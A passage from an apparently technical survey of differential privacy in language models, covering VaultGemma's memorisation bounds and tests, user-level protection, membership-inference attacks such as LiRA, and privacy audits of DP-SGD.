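| Copies | ε for all copies | δ for all copies | Cap on memorisation | Limit on extracting the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
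| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.76 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.86 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.97 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.996 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.999 | 89% |

A code that occurs once is very well protected, but the general bound gives almost no guarantee for one that occurs seven times. Che and colleagues' condition on min-entropy gives a similar result. For one guess and a tolerated risk of 1%, a secret needs about 9.5 bits of min-entropy if it occurs once and 26.8 bits if it occurs seven times. A six-digit code has 19.9 bits, so it meets the condition if it occurs once but not if it occurs seven times.

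A text can also have more than seven copies, because seven is only the number of times the team drew one document, and the web may contain many other copies of the same text. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so drawing it seven times spreads it over about 70 units. However, the table's figures are upper limits for any procedure with VaultGemma's ε and δ, and Ganesh's method could give a tighter figure for VaultGemma itself.

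Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee informally in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. They write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model essentially does not know it, but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to provide it. The first claim is right for a secret that is hard to guess, because at ε = 2 one sequence can raise its chance of appearing by a factor of 7.4 at most. The claim overstates the protection for a fact the model was already fairly likely to give, since one sequence could in principle raise the chance of a correct answer from 12% to 88%.

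### Google's memorisation test

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested the model on about a million training samples, spread uniformly across sources. They gave it 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with at most 10% of the tokens changed. They detected no memorisation, although every Gemma model trained without DP had shown some on such tests.

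Finding no extractable sequences in a sample of a million is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million. The training data contains roughly 13 billion sequences, so tens of thousands could still be extractable. A uniform sample is also unlikely to include many of the most heavily repeated texts, which the guarantee protects least.

The protection greatly reduced the model's accuracy. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP. On an easy set of school science questions, the scores were 51.8% and 71.3%. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so DP may not explain the whole gap. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma to non-private models from about five years earlier, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which scored 6.0% and 51.1% on the same tests.

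### An independent test on repeated text

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tests VaultGemma on text chosen because models are likely to memorise it. The text comes from a public benchmark drawn from the Pile, a large open collection of training text. Each test sequence occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The benchmark excludes continuations that only repeat themselves or copy the opening. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, the test set had 14,460 sequences.

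| Model | Exact completions | Completions with less than 10% changed |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the sequences exactly. When Diwan and colleagues let each model try five times with some randomness, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. When they asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still completed 4.3% exactly.

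These rates do not measure how much VaultGemma memorised. Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained the test sequences. They also had no comparison model trained on the same data without those sequences. Some of the 1,100 completions may be standard phrases that any competent model could continue.

At least one of VaultGemma's completions was not a standard phrase. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash (40 random-looking characters that identify a file), the model produced the second half correctly. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data.

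The comparison with the other models is also hard to interpret. VaultGemma's rate was about 30% below that of Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture. But Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size as VaultGemma, but Meta trained it on different data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, which alone would lower its rate on guessable passages. DP probably accounts for some of the difference, but the experiment does not show how much.

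Diwan and colleagues also tried to elicit personal details with prompts such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. In 2 of 200 queries, the output matched a real person they could find online. In one case, VaultGemma gave the full name of an employee of a London council and the correct employer. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. A model could describe a real person by chance if it combined a common surname with a large employer, and nobody measured how often that happens. There were also fewer than 200 separate attempts, because six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and the model was set to always give the same answer to the same prompt.

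### Why both results fit the guarantee

Google's test and the independent one are consistent with each other and with the guarantee. Most text in a uniform sample of the training data occurs once or a few times, and the guarantee limits how much the model can reveal about it. Text that occurs at least five times in the Pile may occur in dozens or thousands of Google's sequences, and the ε of 2 applies to each sequence separately. For a string as hard to guess as the hash, the general bound on the chance of extraction depends almost entirely on δ. The bound is 0.002% for seven copies, 6% for eleven and 46% for twelve. A correctly completed hash is therefore not evidence that the guarantee was broken if a dozen or more sequences contained it.

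A rough calculation from VaultGemma's training settings shows why the number of copies matters. Training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, so it used each sequence about four times. The clipped gradients of one sequence can add up to a length of about 4C, where C is the clipping threshold. The noise in any one direction adds up to a standard deviation of about 194C, since the noise multiplier was 0.614 and 0.614 × √100,000 ≈ 194. One sequence's contribution is therefore too small to stand out from the noise. A text in 50 sequences could contribute about 200C, which is about as large as the noise, and a text in a thousand sequences could contribute about 4,000C. This assumes that the copies' gradients always have the maximum length and the same direction, so real texts would need more copies to stand out as clearly.

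### Repetition under controlled conditions

Researchers have to plant secrets in the training data to learn how many copies it takes for a model to memorise one. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers. Each secret occurred 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker knew the text that preceded each secret and used that text as the prompt.

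Without DP, extraction rose steeply with repetition, though the number of copies at which this happened varied by model. Gemma 2 2B leaked 47% of the secrets that occurred five times and 88% of those that occurred ten times. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 16% and 64%. Gemma 3 1B leaked almost nothing at up to ten copies, but 62% at fifty. VaultGemma, fine-tuned without DP, leaked 46% at fifty copies because its original guarantee does not cover data added later. To rule out the possibility that some secrets were easier to learn, Noor and colleagues also planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma 2 2B at different frequencies. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

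Clipping gradients without adding noise delayed extraction but did not prevent it. It lowered Llama's extraction rate at ten copies from 64% to nearly zero, but at fifty copies the attacker still recovered every secret. For Gemma 3 1B, the rate at fifty copies was higher with clipping, at 83% instead of 62%. This fits how DP-SGD works, since clipping limits each copy separately and the contributions of fifty copies still add up.

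With DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the attacker recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts across all models and frequencies. Sampling ten random answers per secret did not help, and the results at ε = 3 and ε = 8 were the same. Under the general rule, the guarantee for a secret with fifty copies weakens to ε = 250, which permits almost any leakage, so actual leakage was far below the bound.

The result is encouraging, but there were only 240 attempts per model at fifty copies, so a true extraction rate of about 1% could have gone unnoticed, and a stronger attack might do better. Some of the models also learnt little else from training. VaultGemma's accuracy on a language task with three possible answers was 64% after training with clipping alone but fell to 32%, which is no better than guessing. The Gemma 2 2B result is more informative, because that model's accuracy only fell from 86% to 74% and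 it still leaked none of the secrets.

### Protecting everything a person contributed

If one person supplies many records, a trainer can make all of that person's data the unit of protection. This is called user-level DP, and its ε applies to the whole contribution, however large.

The difference is largest for the most active users. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender wrote 2 messages, the average sender 13 and the most active one 5,049. A record-level ε of 0.01 would be extremely strict, but the general rule still gives the most active sender an ε of about 50.

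*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two ways to provide user-level protection. One is to keep at most k records from each user and run ordinary DP-SGD on those, with enough noise to protect groups of k records. The other is to draw users at random instead of records. The algorithm averages the gradients of several records from each user drawn, clips each average, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped averages.

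Keeping more records per user gives the model more varied text but requires more noise in training. Chua and colleagues measured this trade-off in GPT-2 using perplexity. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With the first method at ε = 1, perplexity on the Enron emails was 35.7 with two records per sender, 34.3 with five and 35.2 with ten. At ε = 8, which required less noise, ten records gave the best result.

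User-level protection made the model worse at predicting emails. Perplexity was about 19 without noise, and with the better method and tuned settings it rose to 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1. On summaries of books, where the unit was a book, perplexity rose much less, from about 24 to 27. The two methods performed almost equally well on both datasets, though drawing users was slightly better in most cases.

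Sampling users works best when each user's records differ. If 16 gradients from a user's records have the same length but point in unrelated directions, their average is about a quarter as long. The trainer can then cut the clipping threshold to a quarter, which reduces the noise by the same factor. If the records are all alike, averaging does not shorten the gradient and this advantage disappears.

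Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on data from hundreds of thousands of users, and found that drawing users was usually better than drawing records, especially with a large computing budget. The 2024 paper lists strict privacy requirements among the conditions that favour drawing users, but Ganesh and Charles's account of the same research reports that these requirements favoured drawing records on a dataset of news articles. Both methods produced better models than no fine-tuning.

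In theory, a trainer could add less noise if most users' gradients were close together. Chua and colleagues tested an algorithm designed for this case and found that it would help only if the distances between gradients were at most about a tenth of the clipping threshold. In their data, the distances were about as large as the threshold, so the algorithm offered no benefit.

User-level protection was impractical for VaultGemma's training data because a web crawl does not record who wrote each passage. Sinha and McKenna say it would be the better choice wherever data clearly belongs to particular users. A company's own fine-tuning data is more likely to meet that condition, and members of the VaultGemma team have since turned to private fine-tuning. In a follow-up talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues compare the risk of memorisation after ordinary fine-tuning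 with the guarantees of JAX Privacy, the software library behind VaultGemma.

### Secrets that several people mention

User-level DP protects what one person wrote, but other people may have written the same thing. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that text therefore has no natural unit of protection. Suppose Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob passes the news on to Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's message to Charlie in the data. Making whole conversations the unit would cover Bob's replies to Alice, but not his conversation with Charlie.

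A secret may concern someone who is not a user. Brown, Lee and colleagues found an Enron email in which an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. The guarantee for the employee's data also protects his wife if the number appears only in his emails, but if the colleague quoted it in a reply, it is in two users' data, and the bound for the two together is 2ε.

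Differential privacy gives the weakest guarantee to secrets that many people share. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for about a year before publishing anything. If a company had trained a model on their emails with user-level DP at ε = 1, the general rule would have given the investigation as a whole an ε of more than 300. Yet the information was still highly sensitive, even though so many people knew about it. Brown, Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no group size above which a shared secret stops being private.

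Removing duplicates before training lowers k for exact copies and, with looser matching, for close variants. It would have done little for the journalists' emails, which discussed the same matter in different words. The removal can also leak information if the privacy guarantee does not cover it. Sometimes no single document contains the secret. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of two documents, one with the information that A is a student of B and the other with the information that B is a professor at a certain university. A model can infer from these where A studies.

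Ideally, differential privacy would give a guarantee for each secret. If the secret were Alice's divorce, the guarantee would compare a model trained on all the data with one trained without any mention of the divorce. But the trainer would first have to find every mention, including indirect ones such as a question about who will have the children. Differential privacy is useful partly because it doesn't require trainers to judge what is sensitive, and a guarantee for each secret would require them to do so.

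Brown, Lee and colleagues question what DP guarantees, but they do not show that shared secrets leak in practice. They accept that the bounds are often loose and that training with DP is better for users than training without it. Noor and colleagues' experiments support this, since DP-SGD protected even secrets with fifty copies from the attacks they tried. But a company cannot rely on that result to promise people that their secrets in its data are safe. Brown, Lee and colleagues therefore recommend training language models only on text that its authors meant for the public, and using private messages only to adapt a model for the person they belong to.

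## Detecting one record: membership inference and privacy audits

The bounds in the earlier sections limit what a model trained with differential privacy could leak, but the actual leakage is often far lower. Researchers measure it mainly with membership inference. An attack's success rate also gives a minimum value for ε, because a smaller ε would make that rate impossible. Privacy audits use this minimum to test a guarantee by experiment.

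### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the simplest membership attack guesses that any record with an error below a chosen threshold was in the training set. This attack confuses training records with records that are easy to predict. A model has a low error on a routine note about a chest infection even if it was not trained on that note, while its error on a note about a rare drug reaction may stay fairly high after training on it.

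*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which applies a separate standard to each record. The attacker tests a record as follows.

1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. For each shadow model, take the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and convert it to a score, φ = log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities do not.
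3. Fit one Gaussian to the scores of the models trained with the record, and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score and the ratio of the two curves' heights at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

5. Guess that the record was in the training set if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose shadow models typically give the correct code for the rare note a probability of 70% if they trained on it and 5% if they did not, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives it 60%, Λ is about 250, which is strong evidence that the note was in the training set. For the routine note, the typical probabilities might be 98% with the note and 97% without it. If the target model gives 98%, Λ is only 1.1. The simple attack would have rated the routine note as more likely to be in the training set, because the model's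 error on it is lower.

Fitting Gaussians lets the attacker estimate how often very unusual scores occur. An attack that only counts how many of 256 shadow models scored higher than the target cannot distinguish a one-in-1,000 event from a one-in-300 event. A version of LiRA that takes less compute trains only models without the record and checks whether the target's confidence is surprisingly high. In tests on CIFAR-10, it was nearly as strong as the full attack. Neither version requires the target's training data, although both work less well if the attacker's data comes from a different source. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false-positive rates for an attacker who can only query the model.

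### Why average accuracy is misleading

The true-positive rate of an attack is the share of training records that it correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. If few of an attacker's candidates were in the training set, flags are reliable only when the false-positive rate is very low. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, including 1,000 cancer-clinic patients whose records were in the training set, and the attack flags 10% of the patients. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 100 patients and about 10,000 other people, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it wrongly flags only about ten people, and about 91% of its flags are correct.

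Average accuracy hides this difference. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. One always identifies a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. They also found that the simple threshold attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it most confidently labelled as training images.

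The table shows their results for three attacks on classifiers trained without DP. The middle attack, from 2019, sets a separate threshold for each image, halfway between the average error on that image for models trained with it and for models trained without it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: true positives at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: true positives at 0.1% false positives |
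|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| A threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Judged by accuracy, the per-image thresholds look like a step backwards, but they identify training images that a single threshold never identifies with confidence.

LiRA tends to identify unusual images. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from other sources to CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the two score curves were for each image. The curves were close together for most ordinary images, further apart for images from a slightly different collection, and furthest apart for images with random wrong labels. Overall measures of overfitting predict this exposure poorly, since two models with the same gap between training and test accuracy could differ a hundredfold in how many images LiRA identified.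 *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* proposes the ratio of test loss to training loss as an easily computed warning sign. The ratio tracked LiRA's success closely, but a single figure for the whole model cannot show which records are exposed.

### From attack success to a lower bound on ε

To turn an attack into an audit, let S in the definition of DP be the set of models for which the attack answers "present". The probability of S is the true-positive rate (TPR) when the record is in the training set and the false-positive rate (FPR) when it is not. DP therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

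ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a ratio of 100 between the two, so ε must be at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if δ is negligible. The same attack is only about 55% accurate on an equal mix of members and non-members, which a guarantee of ε = 0.2 would allow. Low false-positive rates therefore matter for audits as well as for attackers.

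The auditor can only estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates, and the lower of the two is hard to estimate. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and counts 100 true positives and one false positive. At 95% confidence, the true-positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false-positive rate as high as 0.56%, so the auditor can claim only ε ≥ 2.7. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same observed rates, the bound would be about 4.4.

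*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) applied this method to DP-SGD and pointed out that the number of training runs limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can prove. With 500 runs on each dataset and 99% confidence, even an attack that never makes a mistake can only prove ε ≥ 4.54. Proving ε ≥ 8 would take nearly 16,000 runs on each dataset.

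### Stronger attacks on DP-SGD

Jagielski and colleagues inserted artificial records designed to leave a trace in the model, instead of testing natural ones. Existing methods for making such records worked poorly because clipping removed most of their effect. A standard method, which adds a pattern to the corner of some images, never gave a lower bound on ε above 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST, even when the researchers clipped gradients but added no noise, which made the true ε infinite.

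They therefore found the direction in which the training images varied least, created an image pointing that way, and gave it the label that a pre-trained model considered least likely. Few ordinary images move the model in that direction, so the added image's gradient stands out even after clipping. They inserted k copies of the image and divided the resulting lower bound on ε by k, as group privacy allows. Their bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proved ε. Earlier theoretical work had reduced the proved ε by a factor of more than 1,000, and these results ruled out another improvement on that scale.

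*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) closed the remaining gap by giving the attacker every power that the privacy proof allows. This attacker sees the noisy update at every step and can choose the worst possible dataset and gradients. The audited ε then matched the proved one, so nobody can prove a smaller ε for DP-SGD without further assumptions, such as that the attacker sees only the final model. The attacks were much weaker under realistic restrictions of this kind.

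These audits still needed a great many training runs. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, reduced the number by using what is known about the algorithm. The formula with TPR and FPR works for any procedure, but DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, so its trade-off between false alarms and misses should be close to a Gaussian one. An auditor can then estimate the Gaussian parameter μ from an attack's two rates:

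μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

For 10% true positives at 0.1% false positives, μ is about 1.8, which corresponds to ε ≈ 8.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, almost twice the 4.6 from the general formula. On a Gaussian curve with this μ, the attack would also have about 80% true positives at 17% false positives. The general formula gives only ε ≥ 1.5 for those rates, but they lead to the same μ, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate them well. The result is a valid lower bound only if the Gaussian description is accurate for the audited procedure, and a mistake in the code could make it inaccurate.

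### Auditing with a single training run

Training a large model even a few hundred times is infeasible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit a model while training it only once. The auditor prepares m canaries (artificial records that can be planted in the training data) and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about the rest.

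If the procedure satisfies DP with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the same limit as for an observer who starts at 50% confidence. At ε = 4 this is 98.2%. Many correct guesses are therefore evidence of a large ε. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, ε is at least 1.6 with 95% confidence. With 900 of 1,000 right, this lower bound rises to 2.0, and with more guesses at the same accuracy it would approach ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

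In this method, the auditor flips a separate coin for each of the m canaries to decide whether to include it. Steinke and colleagues proved that, when δ = 0, the output of a DP procedure cannot reveal more than ε allows about any one coin, even to somebody who already knows the results of the other flips. The number of correct guesses therefore behaves at worst like the number of heads from r independent tosses of a biased coin, where r is the number of guesses. The audit can use this result instead of the group privacy bound for changing m records at once, which is mε and too weak to be useful. As long as δ is small, one run with m canaries is nearly as informative as m runs with one canary each.

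They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training records. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. When the auditor could see every training step and insert arbitrary gradients, the audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the confidence level is somewhat below the stated 95%.

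Part of the gap comes from the method itself. Steinke and colleagues simulated an ideal case with 100,000 canaries, Gaussian noise and a true ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their best result was 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, which proves only that ε ≥ 2.68. The theorem covers every DP procedure, including any that behave normally in most runs but occasionally leak information about many canaries at once. An auditor who sees only one run cannot rule out that such a leak occurred. At 95% confidence, this possibility multiplies the effect of δ by about 1,300 in the simulation, so even δ = 10⁻⁵ could account for 1.3 percentage points of the correct guesses. DP-SGD is unlikely to leak in this way.

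The method works less well when the auditor can insert only ordinary images and see only the final model. A few canaries provide too little evidence for a confident bound, but the model cannot memorise all of them if there are many. Adding other training data weakened the audit further. The auditor also has no shadow models to identify which canaries are naturally easy. *UniAud* (2025) confirms that one-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows, and also reports that dependence between real audit records weakens these audits.

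Later methods recover some of this power. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method where the auditor sorts the canaries into sets of K, trains on one from each set and guesses which one it was. A blind guess is right one time in K instead of half the time, so each correct guess is stronger evidence. The Gaussian estimate also works with a single run, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) recommends it for getting a tighter bound.

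### How close audits come to the proved ε

Most attackers see only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) found in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that audits with only this access can still get fairly close to the proved ε if the auditor chooses the model's starting weights. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so the auditor can choose ones that make a canary's effect easy to see.

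| Audit | Auditor's access | Proved ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one run | Inserts gradients and sees every step | 8 | 3.5 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, MNIST, 1,000 records | Chooses starting weights and sees the final model | 10 | 7.21 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, MNIST, all records | Same | 10 | 6.48 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, CIFAR-10, 1,000 records | Same | 10 | 6.95 |
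| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, CIFAR-10, all records | Same | 10 | 4.96 |

The auditor who sees every step gets the lower figure only because a one-run audit is statistically weaker. With many runs, that auditor's figure can match the proven ε.

On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the audited ε is 4.96, about half the proved value of 10. An ε of 10 allows odds of 22,000 to one, whereas an ε of 4.96 allows 143 to one. An ordinary attacker also cannot choose the starting weights, unless they supplied the pre-trained model that somebody else fine-tunes. For a typical record in a typical model, the actual leakage is probably lower still. But the results show that withholding the intermediate models does not always make a large ε harmless.

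### Language models

Training dozens of shadow models is rarely affordable for a large language model. For fine-tuned models, auditors can use the original pre-trained model for comparison instead. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score a text c as

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | pre-trained model)

Subtracting the second term corrects for text that was easy to predict anyway, much as LiRA does by using models trained without the record. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with 3,000 canaries added and held out another 3,000 of the same kind. They report μ instead of ε. A perfect attack with this many canaries would score a μ of 7.17, while ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of about 1.67.

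Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text. Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on private data and release only text that the model generates. Even if a canary never appears word for word in that text, it may slightly shift the choice of words across thousands of generated emails. To detect this shift, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the synthetic text and ran the membership attack on that model. Strong membership inference was still possible, although attacking the original fine-tuned model was easier.

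Their main results are for models trained without DP, so they show what the attacks can detect but don't measure how well DP-SGD stops them. The choice of canary also matters a great deal for text.

### Defences without a guarantee

Because DP-SGD lowers accuracy, researchers have proposed many defences that have no formal guarantee but seem to stop membership attacks in practice. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that the usual tests of these defences miss the records at greatest risk.

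Even a true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives is an average over all records, so it can hide severe leakage about a few of them. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the dataset and nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but adding more people to the test can make the average leakage arbitrarily small. Real models have a milder form of the same problem. The researchers used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to calculate a separate true-positive rate for each image. At 0.1% false positives, the attack identified 4% of training images overall, but the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time.

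Because training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, Aerni and colleagues trained 64 per defence and measured the attack only on 500 canaries that imitated the most vulnerable records. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels worked well as canaries. Testing the 500 most vulnerable real images would have given a rate of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

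They applied this test to five defences and adapted both the attack and the canaries to each one:

- HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores but keeps the order of its predictions. An attack that used only the predicted labels for 18 shifted and mirrored copies of an image found almost three times as many training images as LiRA.
- RelaxLoss stops the training error from falling below a set level. LiRA worked without changes, and mislabelled images were highly exposed.
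- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate their predictions, using for each image only the models that had not seen it. A near-duplicate can still carry the information across. The true-positive rate was 13.8% for mislabelled images and 52.7% for mislabelled images that had a duplicate.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images. It seemed to be one of the most private defences in the usual test, but the attack identified 72.2% of mislabelled images.
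- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, so wrong labels make little difference. Images from an unrelated collection were exposed instead, at a rate of up to 65%.

Across the defences, the new test found leakage between 2 and more than 50 times as high as the usual one did.

Aerni and colleagues then treated DP-SGD as another defence without a meaningful guarantee. They used so little noise that the model reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the proved ε was above 10⁸. But attacks on every other defence with similar accuracy had a true-positive rate at least 5.5 times as high. A second version of DP-SGD, with 88% accuracy and ε above 3,000, leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five other defences. Carlini and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a very small amount of noise reduced LiRA to chance level.

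These results, from a single dataset, are evidence that clipping and a little noise stop the attacks known in 2024, including on unusual images. But an ε of 3,000 gives no meaningful guarantee, and nobody has shown that a better attack would fail. Two of the other defences reached slightly higher accuracy, between 92% and 93%, but when the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it no longer gave reasonable protection either. This fits Feldman's theory that the last few points of accuracy depend on memorising rare examples.

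### When records depend on each other

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference*, argue that attackers can be more accurate than the usual DP limits seem to allow. Those limits assume that training records and other records are independent draws from the same population. But real training sets often come from one hospital or one region, and a model can learn what sets that group apart.

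Suppose a hospital in the north trains a model at ε = 0.1, and an attacker tests it on northern patients who were in the training set and southern patients who were not. The model predicts northern patients' notes better, so the attacker guesses "present" for every northern patient and is always right, although the usual limit on attack accuracy at ε = 0.1 is 52.5%. Humphries and colleagues built an artificial dataset of this kind in which standard attacks exceeded every non-trivial limit. When they split two public datasets so that members and non-members differed, attacks on DP models were much more accurate than in earlier studies. The models performed as well on test data as on training data, so an analyst checking for overfitting would have seen no warning.

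But such an attack draws a conclusion about a group, not about a single record. If the hospital removes one northern patient's note and retrains, the attack still guesses "present" for her, which is now wrong. DP guarantees only that her note makes almost no difference to the guess. As Aerni and colleagues explain, DP limits the true- and false-positive rates over repeated training runs with the same target record and the same remaining data. In those runs, the attack flags the northern patient every time, whether or not her note is in the data, so the two rates are equal and the guarantee holds. Humphries and colleagues themselves cite an analysis by Tschantz and colleagues, which similarly concluded that DP offers no guarantee against anyone learning correlations and using them. The insurer who raises Alice's premium after reading a study of smokers is also using a correlation.

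Dependence can also come from the attacker's uncertainty about the other records. Suppose Alice and nine relatives always join a medical study together or not at all, and each record has a guarantee of ε = 0.5. If an attacker knows this but not whether the family joined, evidence about any relative is evidence about Alice. The relevant guarantee is then the one for ten records, ε = 5, which allows odds of 148 to one instead of 1.6 to one. However, withdrawing Alice's record alone would still have changed the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.6.

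Humphries and colleagues are right that a patient whose diagnosis becomes known may take little comfort in the distinction between a group and a single record, and that an analyst may not be able to tell in advance whether a dataset carries this risk. Lowering ε for single records is the wrong remedy, because any useful model of the northern hospital will reflect what its patients have in common.

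The same issue affects audits of models that companies have already released. The auditor cannot randomly choose which records to include in training, and has to compare known training records with others that may be newer or come from elsewhere. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) likens this to an observational study rather than a randomised trial, and develops corrections for the differences between the two sets. Without a correction, an attack that only recognises a document's date would look like evidence of memorisation.

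### What a passed audit leaves open

If an audit's lower bound exceeds the proved ε, the proof or the code contains an error, barring a statistical fluke. Audits have found such errors. If the bound is close to the proved ε, the proof is nearly as tight as it can be for that kind of attacker. If the bound is far below the proved ε, the procedure may be more private than its proof shows, the attack may be weak, or there may have been too few runs or canaries to establish a higher bound.

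In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record during training and drops outliers. The score depends on the other records only through the privately trained model, so they could prove the same ε as for ordinary DP-SGD. Under a wide range of published audits that insert images and use only the final model, the audited ε fell to about 0, with almost no loss of accuracy.

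The filter weakens these audits because it removes their canaries, which are outliers and often mislabelled images, before they can influence the model much. It may also protect any rare records it removes. But a sensitive record that does not look unusual could stay in the data, and the audits would provide little evidence about its privacy. Even when Modi and colleagues designed some canaries to evade the filter, the audited ε was lower than without the filter. They conclude that either the true ε is smaller than theory predicts or existing audits miss some leakage, and they do not treat the low figure as a guarantee.

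Jagielski and colleagues note that finding the smallest valid ε for an arbitrary algorithm is provably intractable, so more computing power alone will not settle its value. They compare audits to cryptographers' attempts to break a cipher. Years of failed attacks are a reason for confidence, but a new attack can overturn it. If a hospital's model has a proved ε of 8 and an audited ε of 0.5, the hospital can tell a patient that the attacks it tried revealed little about the planted records, but the limit it can promise her is still 8.

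## Planted secrets and extraction tests

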